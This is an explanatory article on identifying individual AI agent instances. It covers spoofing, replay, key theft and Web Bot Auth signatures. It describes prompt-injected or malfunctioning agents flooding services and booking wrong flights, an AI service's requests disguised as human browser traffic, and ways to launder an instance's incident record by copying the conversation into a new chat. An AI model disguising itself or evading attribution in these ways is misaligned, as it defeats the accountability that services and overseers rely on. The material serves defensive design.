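# Verifiable identifiers for AI agent instances: spoofing, reuse and per-task identity

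## Identifiers, credentials and the ways an identity can be false

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Agents search the web, book travel, make payments, write code and hand parts of a job to other agents. A verifiable identifier is a name for an agent that outsiders can check. A shop or bank can use it to establish which agent it is dealing with, and an investigator can use it to work out afterwards which agent did what. It is separate from the name of the person or company the agent works for.

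The identity systems in daily use were developed for people. The *Glossary* of the digital identity guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that a "subject" can be a device or a piece of software, but the guidelines use the word only for natural persons. Although most of the glossary's definitions also apply to agents, copying causes difficulty. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that one agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous processes.

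Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to change her flight. The agent sends the airline's server a key, a long random string that the airline gave the customer when she linked her account. The server uses the key to find her account, but the airline still doesn't know who sent the request. It may have come from that agent, from a script the customer ran herself, from another copy of the agent that she started a month ago for a different trip and forgot to stop, or from a thief who found the key in a log file. The four requests can be identical, yet the airline should refuse the thief and would do well to ask the customer about the forgotten copy.

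The customer is the principal, the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. The travel company that runs the program is the operator. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), the paper that proposed identifiers for single running copies, uses the term "deployer" instead. Someone who runs an agent on her own computer is both principal and operator. The airline is the relying party, which checks an identity before acting on it. An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own user, history, memory and tools.

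Chan and colleagues treat an instance as roughly one chat session, so two customers of the same travel company use two instances of one system. If a customer has the agent redo an answer and then continues from both versions, she has two instances, because the two branches can behave differently. The forgotten copy is therefore a different instance from this morning's instance, although both run the same model under the same account.

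### Name, proof and permission

An identifier is a string that refers to one entity. Under NIST's definition, it does so within a given context, and nobody may assign it to anything else in that context. For agents, Chan and colleagues suggest an identifier with one part shared by every instance of a system and another unique to the instance, such as "travelco:48213". *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) is an exploratory draft (version 00, August 2026) by an Anthropic employee and does not state the company's position. It makes an agent's identifier unique only for the issuer that assigned it. An airline's log therefore has to record the issuer and identifier together, since two travel companies might both have a number 48213. Carleton also separates the identifier, which never changes, from the display name, which the platform may change at any time and which nobody should use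 to decide access or assign blame.

An identifier alone proves nothing, because anyone who has seen it can type it. A credential is data that lets its holder prove a claim, such as the right to use that identifier. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) express this requirement in cryptographic terms in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, where an identifier is insufficient unless the relying party can verify that the agent controls it. Their text is version 03, from July 2026, of a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. By September, an IETF working group had adopted the draft and replaced it with a successor, draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

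Authentication means checking such a proof. Authorisation means deciding whether to grant access, and a valid proof does not guarantee it. The airline may be certain that instance 48213 sent the request and still refuse it, because the customer allowed that instance to look up flights but not to pay change fees. By contrast, the random string in the example gives permission to alter bookings on one account but does not prove which instance is using it. In Carleton's draft, a platform can certify that an agent has the role of "responder", but the service that receives the certificate decides what responders may access.

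*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an industry body that maintains login standards, distinguishes two requirements for a service when an agent acts for a user. The service must authenticate the agent software, and it must also authenticate the user and capture what she has delegated. Many services, including the airline in the example, do only the second, so their logs show an agent's action as though the user had taken it herself.

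### Signatures, certificates, tokens and attestation

A public-key signature uses two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer may publish. Software combines a message with the private key to make the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message, and the check fails if even one character has changed.

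A public key is only a number, so the airline also needs to know whose it is. A certificate is an authority's signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular identifier. The airline verifies the signature with the authority's own public key, which it must already have from a source it trusts. For example, the maker of the airline's software may have built the key in.

A bearer token is a credential that works for whoever presents it, like cash. The airline's random string is one. Kasselman and colleagues call such fixed keys an "antipattern" for agents because they have no cryptographic tie to a holder, convey no identity, usually last a long time and are awkward to replace. They are still common. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure of 45.6% for the share of organisations that run their agents on shared keys.

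Proof of possession is a fresh signature showing that the presenter of a credential holds the private key bound to it. In one common form, the relying party sends a number it has never used before, called a nonce, and the presenter signs it. The presenter never sends the private key, so an eavesdropper cannot copy anything that will work next time.

Attestation is signed evidence about the software or hardware that asks for a credential. For example, a security chip in a server might sign a record of which program the machine loaded, and the issuer would compare that record with what it expects before issuing the credential. Such evidence varies greatly in strength. The signals that Kasselman and colleagues list for this check include both hardware-backed measurements and plain assertions by the operator.

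### What can go wrong, and which check catches it

Suppose the travel company now gives each instance a proper ID, which combines an identifier with facts about the instance, such as its operator, its past incidents, or a link to the system card, the developer's description of the system and its tests. Chan and colleagues list four conditions that must hold before the airline can trust that the ID describes the instance accurately: the ID arrives as its author created it, the claimed author did create it, it belongs to the instance that presents it, and the airline trusts the author. They add that meeting all four is still not sufficient. An attacker can exploit a failure of any of the first three, and they have a name for each.

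**Tampering** is a change to the ID on its way from the ID's author to the relying party, such as when someone on the network deletes the line about past incidents. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, prevents this on the connection it protects. However, many services place a gateway or proxy in between that decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again for the next connection, and whoever controls that machine can edit the traffic. If the ID itself is signed, the airline can detect such edits by checking the signature, regardless of who handled the data. TLS also doesn't protect against an ID that was already false when it was sent.

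**ID spoofing** means making up an ID and claiming that a trusted issuer created it. Checking the issuer's signature prevents this, provided that whoever checks the ID has the issuer's real public key and not one supplied by the forger. Checking only the name isn't enough, because some programs identify an AI system by a string in their requests, and Chan and colleagues observe that any attacker can copy such a string.

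**Instance spoofing** is subtler because the attacker attaches a genuine ID to an instance it wasn't issued for. A customer could do this too, for example by giving an agent that has lost its good record the ID of an agent with a clean one. The issuer's signature doesn't prevent this, because it also verifies on a copy. The airline needs a way to link the ID to what the instance sends. Chan and colleagues propose binding the ID to each output, and point to C2PA, a standard for attaching signed statements of origin to images and other media, as a model. The travel company could put a public key into the ID and give the matching private key only to the software that runs that instance, which then signs every request. Someone who copied the ID but lacked the private key couldn't produce valid signatures.

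Even this binding can't distinguish an instance from a clone that has the same key. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce an instance's uniqueness without tying it to hardware. Misuse is even harder to prevent when the ID's holder is willing to help. Chan and colleagues concede that people could lend IDs or use them to obtain goods for someone else, which they compare to adults buying alcohol for minors. A signature check can't tell whether a holder is making a request for itself or as a favour, but Chan and colleagues think fear of a damaged reputation might deter some lenders.

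Two more threats can arise even after the ID has passed every test so far. The first is **replay**, in which an attacker resends a captured valid message or token. Suppose the agent signs a request to change the flight and pay a fee of 90 dollars. An attacker who obtains a copy and sends it again may cause a second charge, and the signature will verify because neither it nor the message has changed. NIST's definition of a digital signature states that signatures do not protect against replay. Protection requires the signed part to include something that restricts reuse, such as a nonce that the airline remembers and refuses to accept twice, an expiry time, or the name of the intended recipient. With an expiry time alone, the message can still be replayed until it expires. Encryption keeps eavesdroppers on the network from capturing the message but does not protect against replay of a copy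 taken from a log file or a crash dump.

An attacker who captures a signed request can only replay it unchanged, but one who captures a bearer token can write new requests, with a different flight and a larger sum, until the token expires. Shorter lifetimes leave less time for this. The sample grant in Carleton's draft, which is still a bearer credential, expires 300 seconds after issue, but an attacker who exchanges it in time receives an access token with its own lifetime.

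**Theft of the private key** defeats nearly everything above. The thief can sign new requests, answer a fresh challenge and present the real certificate, and each check will succeed because it tests for possession of the key, which the thief now has. The remaining defences make theft harder or limit its consequences. Kasselman and colleagues recommend keeping keys in isolated hardware where it is available, which makes them harder to steal, and issuing credentials that expire soon. They also forbid giving the language model any access to the agent's credentials, because a model that can see a key may reveal it under prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the model reads as instructions.

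Prompt injection can also do harm without any theft. If a hostile web page persuades the customer's agent to book the wrong flight, the right instance makes the request with the right key, and nothing about its identity is false. Otsuka and colleagues make the general point that a credential verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

### Trusting the issuer

Cryptography can settle the first three of Chan and colleagues' conditions, within the limits just described. It cannot settle the last, that the relying party must trust the author of the ID, and their paper leaves that out as too large a social question. For the airline, this trust depends on whether the travel company gives each instance its own ID and guards its signing key.

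In Carleton's draft, an administrator records once that the service accepts a given issuer, and the service's authorisation server must then accept identifiers it has never seen before, so long as that issuer has signed for them. This spares customers from registering every agent by hand. But a dishonest platform, or a thief with the platform's signing key, could invent agents at will and have each of them recognised, though what they could then do would depend on the permissions the service attaches to them. An issuer can also fail by vouching for anyone. South describes services with open registration, where any program can register itself and receive an identifier with no link to a real developer or organisation. Such an identifier may be technically authentic, but the airline would learn almost nothing from it.

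An honest and careful issuer can still issue an inaccurate ID. Chan and colleagues distinguish verifiability from accuracy for this reason. They give the example of GPT-4, whose system card, as of April 2024, OpenAI had not updated since the original release, even though it had released new versions of the model. An ID that linked to that card could have been signed, bound to its instance and unaltered in transit, and still have described an older model. Chan and colleagues suggest regular audits of IDs' contents.

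They also worry that people will put too much trust in IDs whose checks are weak. If a thief's agent impersonates the customer's agent and sends spam or attacks a website, the record will point to the customer, who may have neither the money nor the expertise to show where the ID system failed. They advise investigators not to treat an ID as the sole or conclusive evidence of who acted.

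## The case for identifying each instance: IDs for AI Systems

An airline that knows which customer an agent acts for can bill her and direct complaints to her. But Chan and colleagues argue that a user account only separates one user's activity from another's, so it can't distinguish between instances acting for the same user. Suppose the customer has two instances running. One is changing her flight. The other, which is comparing hotels, has read a web page containing an attacker's hidden instructions and has begun to flood the airline's server with malformed requests. The airline would like to block the second and let the first finish, but if it can see only her account, it has to block both or neither.

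Two instances run by the same user can also behave differently because she gave them different instructions or because one malfunctions. Identifying the model wouldn't help. Otsuka and colleagues note that an attacker can inject a prompt, steal credentials or abuse an agent's tools without changing the model.

### What accounts, keys and addresses leave out

An API key, like the random string the airline gave the customer, usually belongs to a user or a device and works at one service, so it can't show what the same agent did at the hotel. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describe a similar problem with OAuth tokens, which carry the limited permissions a user grants when she lets one program into her account at another. Such a token can't connect an agent's acts across services or connect sub-agents to the agent that created them. If the travel agent starts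 five helpers to search five airlines and one of them misbehaves, the token doesn't link that helper to the travel agent. These tokens also don't cover agents that deal directly with each other. An IP address, the number that routes traffic to a machine, may change over time, and several people may share one.

An agent's ID does not by itself show who gave the agent its orders. In November 2026, Biometric Update's *Indicio* reported on a webinar by Indicio, a company that sells digital credentials, about an imaginary traveller whose household assistant redeems 120,000 of her airline miles overnight. Her husband may have asked about a flight, or someone may have hijacked the account. As Indicio points out, a separate key for each agent would tell the airline only which agent acted. The 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues addresses this with a separate mechanism called identity binding, in which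 someone authenticates a person or company and then links that identity to the agent or its actions. An agent's ID can carry the link, and a trusted intermediary can withhold the person's name until someone with authority asks for it.

Investigators have reason to tell AI agents apart even if they care only about the humans behind them. In the law article *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call the tie between an AI's action and a human principal "thin" identity. They observe that establishing this tie requires distinguishing AIs from one another, because otherwise the law may attribute one agent's action to another agent's principal.

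### What surveys of firms have found

Many firms have trouble telling AI agents from staff, so they are some way from telling one agent instance from another. In *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, a survey report for the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes cloud security, Baron (2026) reports that 68% of organisations could not "very clearly" distinguish the actions of AI agents from those of humans. The 68% therefore includes organisations that could tell them apart only fairly well. The press release, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), drops "very", and by November Biometric Update had relayed an Indicio speaker's claim that 68% of professionals could not tell the two apart.

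In the same survey, however, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the context or person that triggered them, though only 25% agreed strongly. Respondents were also asked how an agent's identity usually appears when it acts, and could give several answers. 43% named a shared service account, 31% a human user's identity and 36% a dedicated identity for the agent. A dedicated identity is the closest of these to what Chan and colleagues propose, but it may still cover many instances.

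The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026 about their own organisations. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions. A second vendor, Strata Identity, commissioned another survey, in which 84% of respondents doubted that they could pass an audit of agent behaviour or access controls (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Strata Identity's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents starts with identity governance* (2026) reports that this survey had more than 285 respondents, of whom 18% were highly confident that they could manage agent identities. Both sponsors sell products meant to solve these problems, so the exact percentages warrant some caution, but the results make it plausible that attribution inside firms is patchy. Neither survey covered whether instance-level IDs would improve it.

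### What the ID contains

Chan and colleagues write the two-part identifier as `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. The system identifier should change when the underlying model does, so ChatGPT running on GPT-4 would have a different system identifier from ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. The instance identifier could be random or could encode useful information, such as when the instance started.

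The rest of the ID consists of attributes, which can be any information relevant to the instance. An attribute may concern behaviour (past incidents), properties (test results), context (the standing instructions the instance received) or relationships (which instances created it and which it has created). Each kind can be more or less specific. For example, an incident record might cover only this instance, everything this user has run, or every instance of the 9 April 2024 version of GPT-4. Similarly, an aircraft's tail number can be used to look up its incident and maintenance history.

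"IDs for AI Systems" suggests a modest starting set: a system card, a database of incidents for the system, and the IDs of the instance's ancestors and descendants. Only the last item differs from one instance to the next, and the paper proposes it as a simple way to test whether instance-level identification is worth having.

The agent sends the ID with each request, and the service that receives the request should pass the ID on to the people affected. For instance, a bank that carries out a payment for an agent should show the ID to the payee.

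### Three scenarios and their alternatives

The 2024 paper supports these claims by argument from three hypothetical cases and reports no trial. For each case, it describes what people could do without IDs, which makes the cases fairly easy to weigh.

**A malfunctioning agent.** A user leaves an agent running that gathers recommendations across many sites. It malfunctions without her noticing, spams discussion forums, overloads services and sends prompt injections to other agents. If the agent has an ID, each service blocks the ID and reports it to the deployer, who sees several complaints about the same ID, investigates and can shut the agent down. Without IDs, each service could revoke the agent's key and block its IP address, but the agent could continue at services that had not yet encountered it, and the deployer could not easily tell that the complaints concerned a single agent. A service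 could also warn the user. Chan and colleagues concede that with a good interface she might well stop the agent herself, but they defend IDs as a backup for users who are careless or run many agents. They don't know how much harm such disruption would do, and they admit that a deployer might ignore the reports.

**Certification.** Before a user's agent passes sensitive information to a travel company's agent, the user wants to know that nobody has hijacked the company's agent. A trusted third party can check that agent's interaction history for prompt injections while it runs and add a certificate to its ID. The third party could instead send the certificate straight to the user, but it would still need an identifier to show which agent it had checked. Instance-level IDs are most necessary in this case, because a certificate for the company's whole system wouldn't show what this particular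 instance had read.

The drawback is that the third party sees the entire history, unless it only tests the agent's behaviour. Certifiers may also fail to do their job. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, later TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking anything. They cite a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman, whose evidence suggested that sites with TRUSTe's certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one. A certificate can also go out of date, for example if an instance reads a hostile page after it is certified, and the 2025 paper leaves open when an issuer should revoke a certificate.

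**Scam calls.** A user tells an agent to run a telephone scam. The agent creates sub-agents, perhaps at several deployers, which make calls through a telephone company that records each agent's ID with the call. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the deployers, with a warrant if necessary, and follow the links from each sub-agent to its parent until they reach the first agent and its user. Without IDs, the police could ask internet providers to trace the IP addresses, if the telephone company kept them. Chan and colleagues claim only that IDs might save time here, and they grant that scammers could choose deployers without IDs or run their own agents. The telephone company would then have to refuse service to agents without IDs.

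The chain from child to parent is also weak when the first agent asks a second company for a new instance. That company sees an ordinary customer's request and learns about the parent only if the request includes the parent's ID, which a scammer has a strong reason to leave out.

### When a new ID is due

Identifying each instance requires deciding where one instance ends and the next begins. The 2024 paper defines an instance by its causal history, meaning one initial user and one history of interaction. What a different instance did is irrelevant by default, unless the two have interacted or have changed something they share, such as a bank account. The 2025 paper adds the available tools and the memory to the definition. It compares an instance to a process in an operating system, which gives each running program its own number. Chan and colleagues suggest rules for five cases, listed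 below.

| Event | Identifier | Link |
|---|---|---|
| The user opens a new chat | New instance identifier | None |
| The user reloads a saved chat | The original one stays | If the deployer prefers a new one, it links to the original |
| The user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions | A separate one for each branch | Both link to the ancestor |
| The deployer's software builds a composite out of several instances | A new one for the composite | To each of its parts |
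| The user fine-tunes the system, training it further on chosen data | A new system identifier | To the original system's identifier |

A reloaded chat keeps its identifier because its old incidents and context still help to explain what it does. A composite needs its own identifier because its parts may keep running alongside it. *IDs for AI Systems* adds that the exact boundaries of an instance matter less than they seem to. One could equally define a branch to include the history before the split, and anyone checking the ID would find the same relevant facts as long as the ancestor link exists. The scheme therefore depends mostly on these links, which exist only where the deployer can see what has happened.

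The easiest way to break the link between one instance's identifier and the next is to copy and paste. Suppose instance 48213 has collected several complaints, and the customer copies her side of the conversation into a new chat. The deployer's software issues a new identifier with no link to the old one. The new instance has received the same inputs, including any hostile text, but its record is clean. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this evasion. A deployer could check a user's instances for similar inputs, but they consider this invasive and perhaps suitable only for high-stakes uses. The check would also miss a user who pasted the text into another company's chat.

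Composites can escape identification in much the same way. A user can write a program that sends questions to instances A and B, merges the answers and acts on the result. The deployers of A and B see two ordinary instances, and neither gives an ID to the combined system. Arbel and colleagues wrote in 2026 that a "single" agent is often an ensemble of instances based on several models, though this may have looked like an edge case in 2024.

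Memory is another difficulty because the main definition in the 2024 paper leaves it out and none of the five rules mentions it. If two chats share a store of remembered facts, text that an attacker plants through the first can influence the second. The chats are then causally connected, but their IDs are unconnected under the rule for new chats.

Arbel and colleagues raise a more basic doubt, about whether the instance is the right unit to identify. Besides thin identity, they want what they call "thick" identity, which means sorting AIs into persistent entities with coherent goals, so that a legal penalty lands on the entity whose behaviour it is meant to change. An instance need not be such an entity, because a swarm of copies may pursue one goal or its members may work against each other. They list Chan and colleagues' scheme among approaches that could solve the thin problem but not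 the thick one. They propose instead a new legal form, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run, with a digital certificate on each of its acts. Thick identity matters if the law is to deter AIs directly, but identifying instances is enough for an investigator who wants to know which running copy sent a request and what it had read beforehand.

### Tracking, lending and agents without a deployer

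The ID helps with the malfunctioning agent because it stays the same across services, but that also makes it useful to anyone who wants to track the customer. Chan and colleagues compare the risk to cookies, the small files advertisers use to recognise a browser across websites. The ID alone reveals nothing about her, but the times and details of an instance's activities might. So might the deployer's record of which ID belongs to which account, if a thief steals it or a government demands it. An instance that runs for months could disclose a good deal about her preferences, and businesses or political campaigns could then try to influence her through it. The 2025 paper adds that an attacker with leaked logs could pick out valuable targets, see which sites an agent often uses and plant prompt injections there.

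According to Biometric Update, Indicio objects that any key an agent shows everywhere allows tracking, and would instead give the agent an unlinkable connection to each business. Changing identifiers frequently would have a similar effect. Either measure protects the customer, but it also prevents several services from discovering that they are complaining about the same agent, unless the deployer or another trusted party can link the agent's interactions. Chan and colleagues favour selective disclosure, in which each party sees only the attributes it needs and perhaps only the authorities can learn the user's name. They concede that it is hard to stop a recipient from sharing what it has learned.

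Fear of a damaged reputation seems less likely to deter people from lending an instance's ID than from lending their own. A new chat session has no reputation to lose, and its user can open another. The deterrent would be stronger if incidents also counted against the user, but the ID would then have to carry information about her, which would reduce her privacy. Chan and colleagues worry that services could use scores based on such information to turn some users away unfairly, for example because of a trait that merely correlates with fraud.

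False accusation after spoofing is the more serious risk for the customer. "IDs for AI Systems" advises against basing a case on an ID alone, and recommends that everyone who can see an ID also be able to see when it has been compromised. It doesn't explain how to do this, and it lists ways to limit the damage from failed verification as a subject for further research.

The rules in the table all assume a deployer, but someone who runs an agent on her own computer has none. If services began to require IDs, she would have to move to a commercial deployer or lose access. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues website certificates automatically, and imagine a similar service working with the software that people use to run models themselves. They leave the difficult details to others. Let's Encrypt can test whether an applicant controls a particular domain name,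 but a session on a laptop has nothing comparable to test. Its owner could also request a new ID whenever the old one became inconvenient. For such agents, the 2025 paper proposes relying partly on incident reports from the people and agents who deal with them.

### Limited trials in high-stakes uses

"IDs for AI Systems" recommends limited experiments with IDs, especially where an agent can have a large effect on the world. It names two such settings, large financial transactions and services that let an agent contact humans, such as telephone networks and crowdwork platforms. It opposes a universal requirement. A payment service might cap the number of requests from an instance without an ID, but it should still allow that instance access.

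Airlines have so far chosen cruder policies. According to Biometric Update, United said in November 2026 that it would block unauthorised third-party agents after unintended purchases and misuse of its loyalty accounts. Delta lets agents book through a customer's authenticated account and holds the customer responsible. Because Delta's policy identifies only the customer, under it the airline in the opening example could not stop one instance without also stopping the other.

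Adoption is also a problem, because an ID is useful only if the other party recognises it. Chan and colleagues point out that a service can't easily require IDs if it also deals with ordinary software, which doesn't have them. A dominant company might refuse to recognise its competitors' IDs to shut them out. And a weak standard is hard to replace once it is widespread. Their example is the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange information about where to send traffic. The protocol doesn't verify that information, and in 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within Pakistan accidentally took it down worldwide. Networks have been slow to adopt a verifiable version since then.

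## Agents on the open web: false names and signed requests

Before an airline can tell one instance from another, it has to know whose agents are visiting its website, and on the open web it often can't be sure even of that. A program that requests a web page sends lines of text, called headers, with its request. One header, the User-Agent, names the software making the request. For example, the agent that fetches pages for ChatGPT's users includes "ChatGPT-User/1.0" in this header. The sender writes the header, so anyone can write a program that sends the same text.

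The User-Agent causes trouble for honest operators too. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent working through an ordinary browser such as Chromium has to give the browser's name so that pages display correctly. But its operator would also like the site to recognise the agent.

Copying a bot's name is more useful to attackers than it used to be. According to TechRadar's *Major AI agents are being spoofed*, security teams used to assume that good bots only read pages. But agents that book hotels or buy tickets have to log in and fill in checkout forms. A site that serves them must accept logins and form submissions from bots, and an attacker who uses an agent's name may get the same access.

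### What IP addresses add

Many operators also publish the IP addresses their agents connect from, so a site can check each visitor's address against the list. An address is harder to fake than a name, because the site sends its reply there. But an agent company often rents machines from a cloud platform, which owns the addresses and publishes its own lists of them. Meunier and Major note that little connects such a list to the company renting the machines. A company can buy its own addresses, but this is slow and expensive, and the addresses may have a bad reputation from a previous owner.

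An agent running on a customer's own computer connects from the customer's home IP address, which isn't on any operator's list. *The AI Agent Identity Crisis*, by the bot-protection vendor DataDome, gives this as one reason so many agents rely on the User-Agent alone. DataDome adds that some operators publish lists but don't maintain them.

Some AI services send requests that look like human traffic. DataDome observed requests from Grok, xAI's assistant, that came from residential IP addresses and carried the User-Agent of an iPhone or a Mac. A site can't block these requests by their headers without also blocking human visitors. Fortune (2026) cites a University of Bamberg study that found "soft block" rates of 7% to 15% from detection systems misfiring on real traffic.

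### DataDome's test of copied names

DataDome sent requests with ChatGPT's User-Agent to 698,214 reachable websites to see how they respond to a copied name. It counted a request as allowed if the site didn't block it or challenge it, for instance with a puzzle. Of the sites, 79.7% allowed the request and 17.8% stopped it. The company doesn't explain the remaining 2.5%. OpenAI publishes the addresses that ChatGPT-User connects from, so the sites could have detected the copy.

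DataDome's test doesn't establish its conclusion that nearly 80% of websites can't tell a legitimate agent from an impostor. A site that shows its home page to everyone counts as having allowed the request, even if it would have checked the visitor at the login page. DataDome doesn't state which pages it requested, from which addresses, or when. It also doesn't compare the results with those for an ordinary browser's name or an unknown bot's, so readers can't tell how many sites allowed the request because it used the name ChatGPT. The test does show that sites seldom block a request for using a copied name, at least on the pages DataDome tried.

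Impersonation appears to be common in absolute terms but a small share of AI agent traffic, according to DataDome's own figures. The company recorded 7.9 billion AI agent requests in January and February 2026. It found 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of Meta-externalagent, a Meta bot, and 7.9 million that falsely used ChatGPT-User. PerplexityBot had the highest rate of impersonation, at nearly 2.4%. The impersonation figures include only the fakes that DataDome caught.

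### How Web Bot Auth works

Agreeing a secret with each website, as the airline did with its customer, is impractical for the operator of an agent that may visit any site. Web Bot Auth, developed by an IETF working group, gives agents a name that sites can check without prior arrangement. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), an IETF standard for signing chosen parts of a web request. The current draft, by Meunier of the network company Cloudflare and Major of Google, narrows the standard's many options to a few rules for bots.

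Suppose the travel company adopts it. The company creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a file called a directory, at a fixed location on its domain. Before an agent contacts the airline, the company's software lists the parts of the request it will sign, adds creation and expiry times, and signs the resulting text with the private key. The agent then sends the request with three extra headers. The example below adapts Meunier and Major's sample to the airline, with a shortened fingerprint and signature.

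```
GET /bookings/change-options HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://travelco.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
                 created=1790000000;
                 expires=1790003600;
                 keyid="ba3e64==";
                 tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:abc==:
```

The Signature-Agent header gives the airline the directory's address. Signature-Input lists the signed parts, which here are the airline's host name ("@authority") and the Signature-Agent header itself. The two long numbers are times an hour apart, in seconds since the start of 1970. The "keyid" is a fingerprint of the public key. The tag marks the signature as made for Web Bot Auth, and the last header contains the signature.

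When the request arrives, the airline's server looks for a stored copy of the travel company's directory. If it has none, it fetches the directory over an encrypted connection. It picks the key whose fingerprint matches, rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, and checks the signature and the times. It can then store the directory and check later requests without fetching it again.

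Meunier and Major advise sites to distinguish a signature that fails the check from one they can't check, for example because the travel company's server is down. An outage isn't evidence of fraud, but it doesn't give the site a reason to trust the request either. Fetching from an address chosen by a stranger is also risky, because an attacker could name a machine inside the airline's own network. The airline's server should refuse to fetch from those internal addresses.

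An attacker can also spoof an ID if a site looks up stored keys by fingerprint alone. Suppose he publishes a key in his own directory and visits the airline under his own name, so that the airline stores the key. He then signs another request with that key but names travelco.example in the Signature-Agent header. The airline finds his key by its fingerprint, verifies the signature, and logs the request as the travel company's. The travel company can't detect this, because the airline never fetches its directory. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up each key together with the address where it was published.

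*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) is an IETF working group draft, not yet a standard. According to the IETF's record, version 00 replaced an earlier draft from outside the group on 1 September 2026 and expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group updates it. Meunier and Major name one deployment, a demonstration server at Cloudflare. They also mention that existing deployments still send an older form of the Signature-Agent header, so some operators already sign their requests, but the draft doesn't identify them.

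### What a thief can do with a captured signature

Suppose a thief finds the sample request in a log file. The signature is useless at other sites because it covers the airline's host name, but it works at the airline for the rest of the hour. It doesn't cover the path, the body or the method (which distinguishes reading a page from submitting a form). The thief can therefore attach the three extra headers to his own form submission on a different page, and the signature will still verify.

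This minimal signature follows the rules. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours, and they encourage but don't require agents to sign more of the request. Each addition further limits what the thief can do, as the table shows for a site that doesn't require a nonce.

| What the signature covers | What a thief can send before it expires |
|---|---|
| Host name | Any request to the same site |
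| Host name and method | Any request with that method, to any page on the site |
| Host name, method and path | A request to the same page, with new query parameters or a new body |
| Method and full address, including the query | The same request with a new body |
| Method, full address and a digest of the body | The same request again |

A digest is a short fingerprint of a request's body that changes if anyone edits the body. Meunier and Major leave it optional because most automated traffic only reads pages, and requiring one would force agents to hold each body in memory before sending it. That makes sense for a search crawler, but an agent that changes flights puts the flight number and the sum in the body, so the airline would do well to ask for a digest, which the protocol permits.

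Even with a digest, the thief could repeat the 90-dollar payment from the earlier example. A nonce can prevent this, but Meunier and Major let each site decide whether to require one. A site that does must check and record each nonce in a single step across all its servers. Otherwise, two copies that reach different servers at the same moment could both succeed. A nonce also offers no protection until the genuine request has arrived. Someone who controls a proxy could hold back the original and first send a version with the same nonce, changing any parts the signature doesn't cover.

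Operators and sites have an incentive to adopt weaker practices that save data and computing time. An agent transmits less data if it sends the same signature repeatedly, because web connections can compress a repeated header. Checking signatures takes computing time, so a site may check one and then issue a session credential for later requests. A reused signature works like a bearer token, and a session credential can too. Meunier and Major warn against using one signature for many requests.

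A captured signature lets the thief use the travel company's name but doesn't give him access to the customer's account. The random string that does may well be in the same log entry. With both, he could alter her booking, and the airline would record a verified request from the travel company. This would work with any signature in the table that doesn't cover the changes he makes, unless the airline had also bound the string to a key.

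An attacker who steals the travel company's private key can sign anything with it. Meunier and Major define no way to revoke a key. The company can remove the key from its directory, but each site may continue to accept it until the site's stored copy of the directory expires. Their sample directory lets sites keep a copy for one day (86,400 seconds).

### Operator, instance and customer

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at travelco.example signed certain parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. In practice the airline can usually find the operator from the domain, but it still has to know that travelco.example belongs to the travel company and not to someone who registered a similar name. The protocol helps honest operators who want sites to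 recognise their agents, but an operator whose agents have earned a bad reputation can start again at a new address.

If the travel company uses one key for all its instances, the airline can't tell instance 48213 from the forgotten copy. Meunier and Major recommend a separate key for each automated client. However, they suggest names for roles, such as "news-aggregator-bot", and advise against long-lived unique key identifiers because sites could use them for tracking.

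The protocol allows an agent to sign additional headers. The travel company could put an instance identifier of the kind Chan and colleagues propose into such a header, and the signature would prevent anyone else from changing it. The airline would then have the company's signed statement that instance 48213 sent the request, but would still have to trust the company to label its instances correctly.

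Meunier and Major deliberately leave the authentication of people and the delegation of authority out of their draft, and they warn that a key tied to one person would expose her to tracking. In their example of a request with two signatures, Alice's agent uses a browser that another company runs remotely. The agent signs the request, and the browser adds a signature that covers the agent's. The website can verify that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature. It can't verify that the agent authorised the browser to act for it, or what Alice wanted.

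Payment companies have a stronger reason to identify the customer. DataDome lists Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay alongside Web Bot Auth as protections against impersonation. Visa's protocol gives the merchant information about the customer as well as the agent.

If something goes wrong, an investigator can use the airline's log to trace the request to the travel company, provided the airline kept the signed text, the signature and the public key. The airline needs its own copy of the key because operators remove old keys from their directories. The investigator would need the travel company's records to connect the request to an instance and a customer. The company couldn't plausibly claim that the airline had made the signature, since the airline never had the private key, but it could still claim that a thief had used the key or replayed a request.

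A request with a valid signature can also be an attack. DataDome reports that attackers have used ChatGPT's infrastructure for an SQL injection, which inserts database commands into a web form. Such a request would come from the real operator, so any signature on it would be valid.

### Airlines in November 2026

Signatures help a site recognise agents it has decided to admit, but they don't help it detect other agents, because an unsigned request may come from a person or a program, as Meunier and Major stress.

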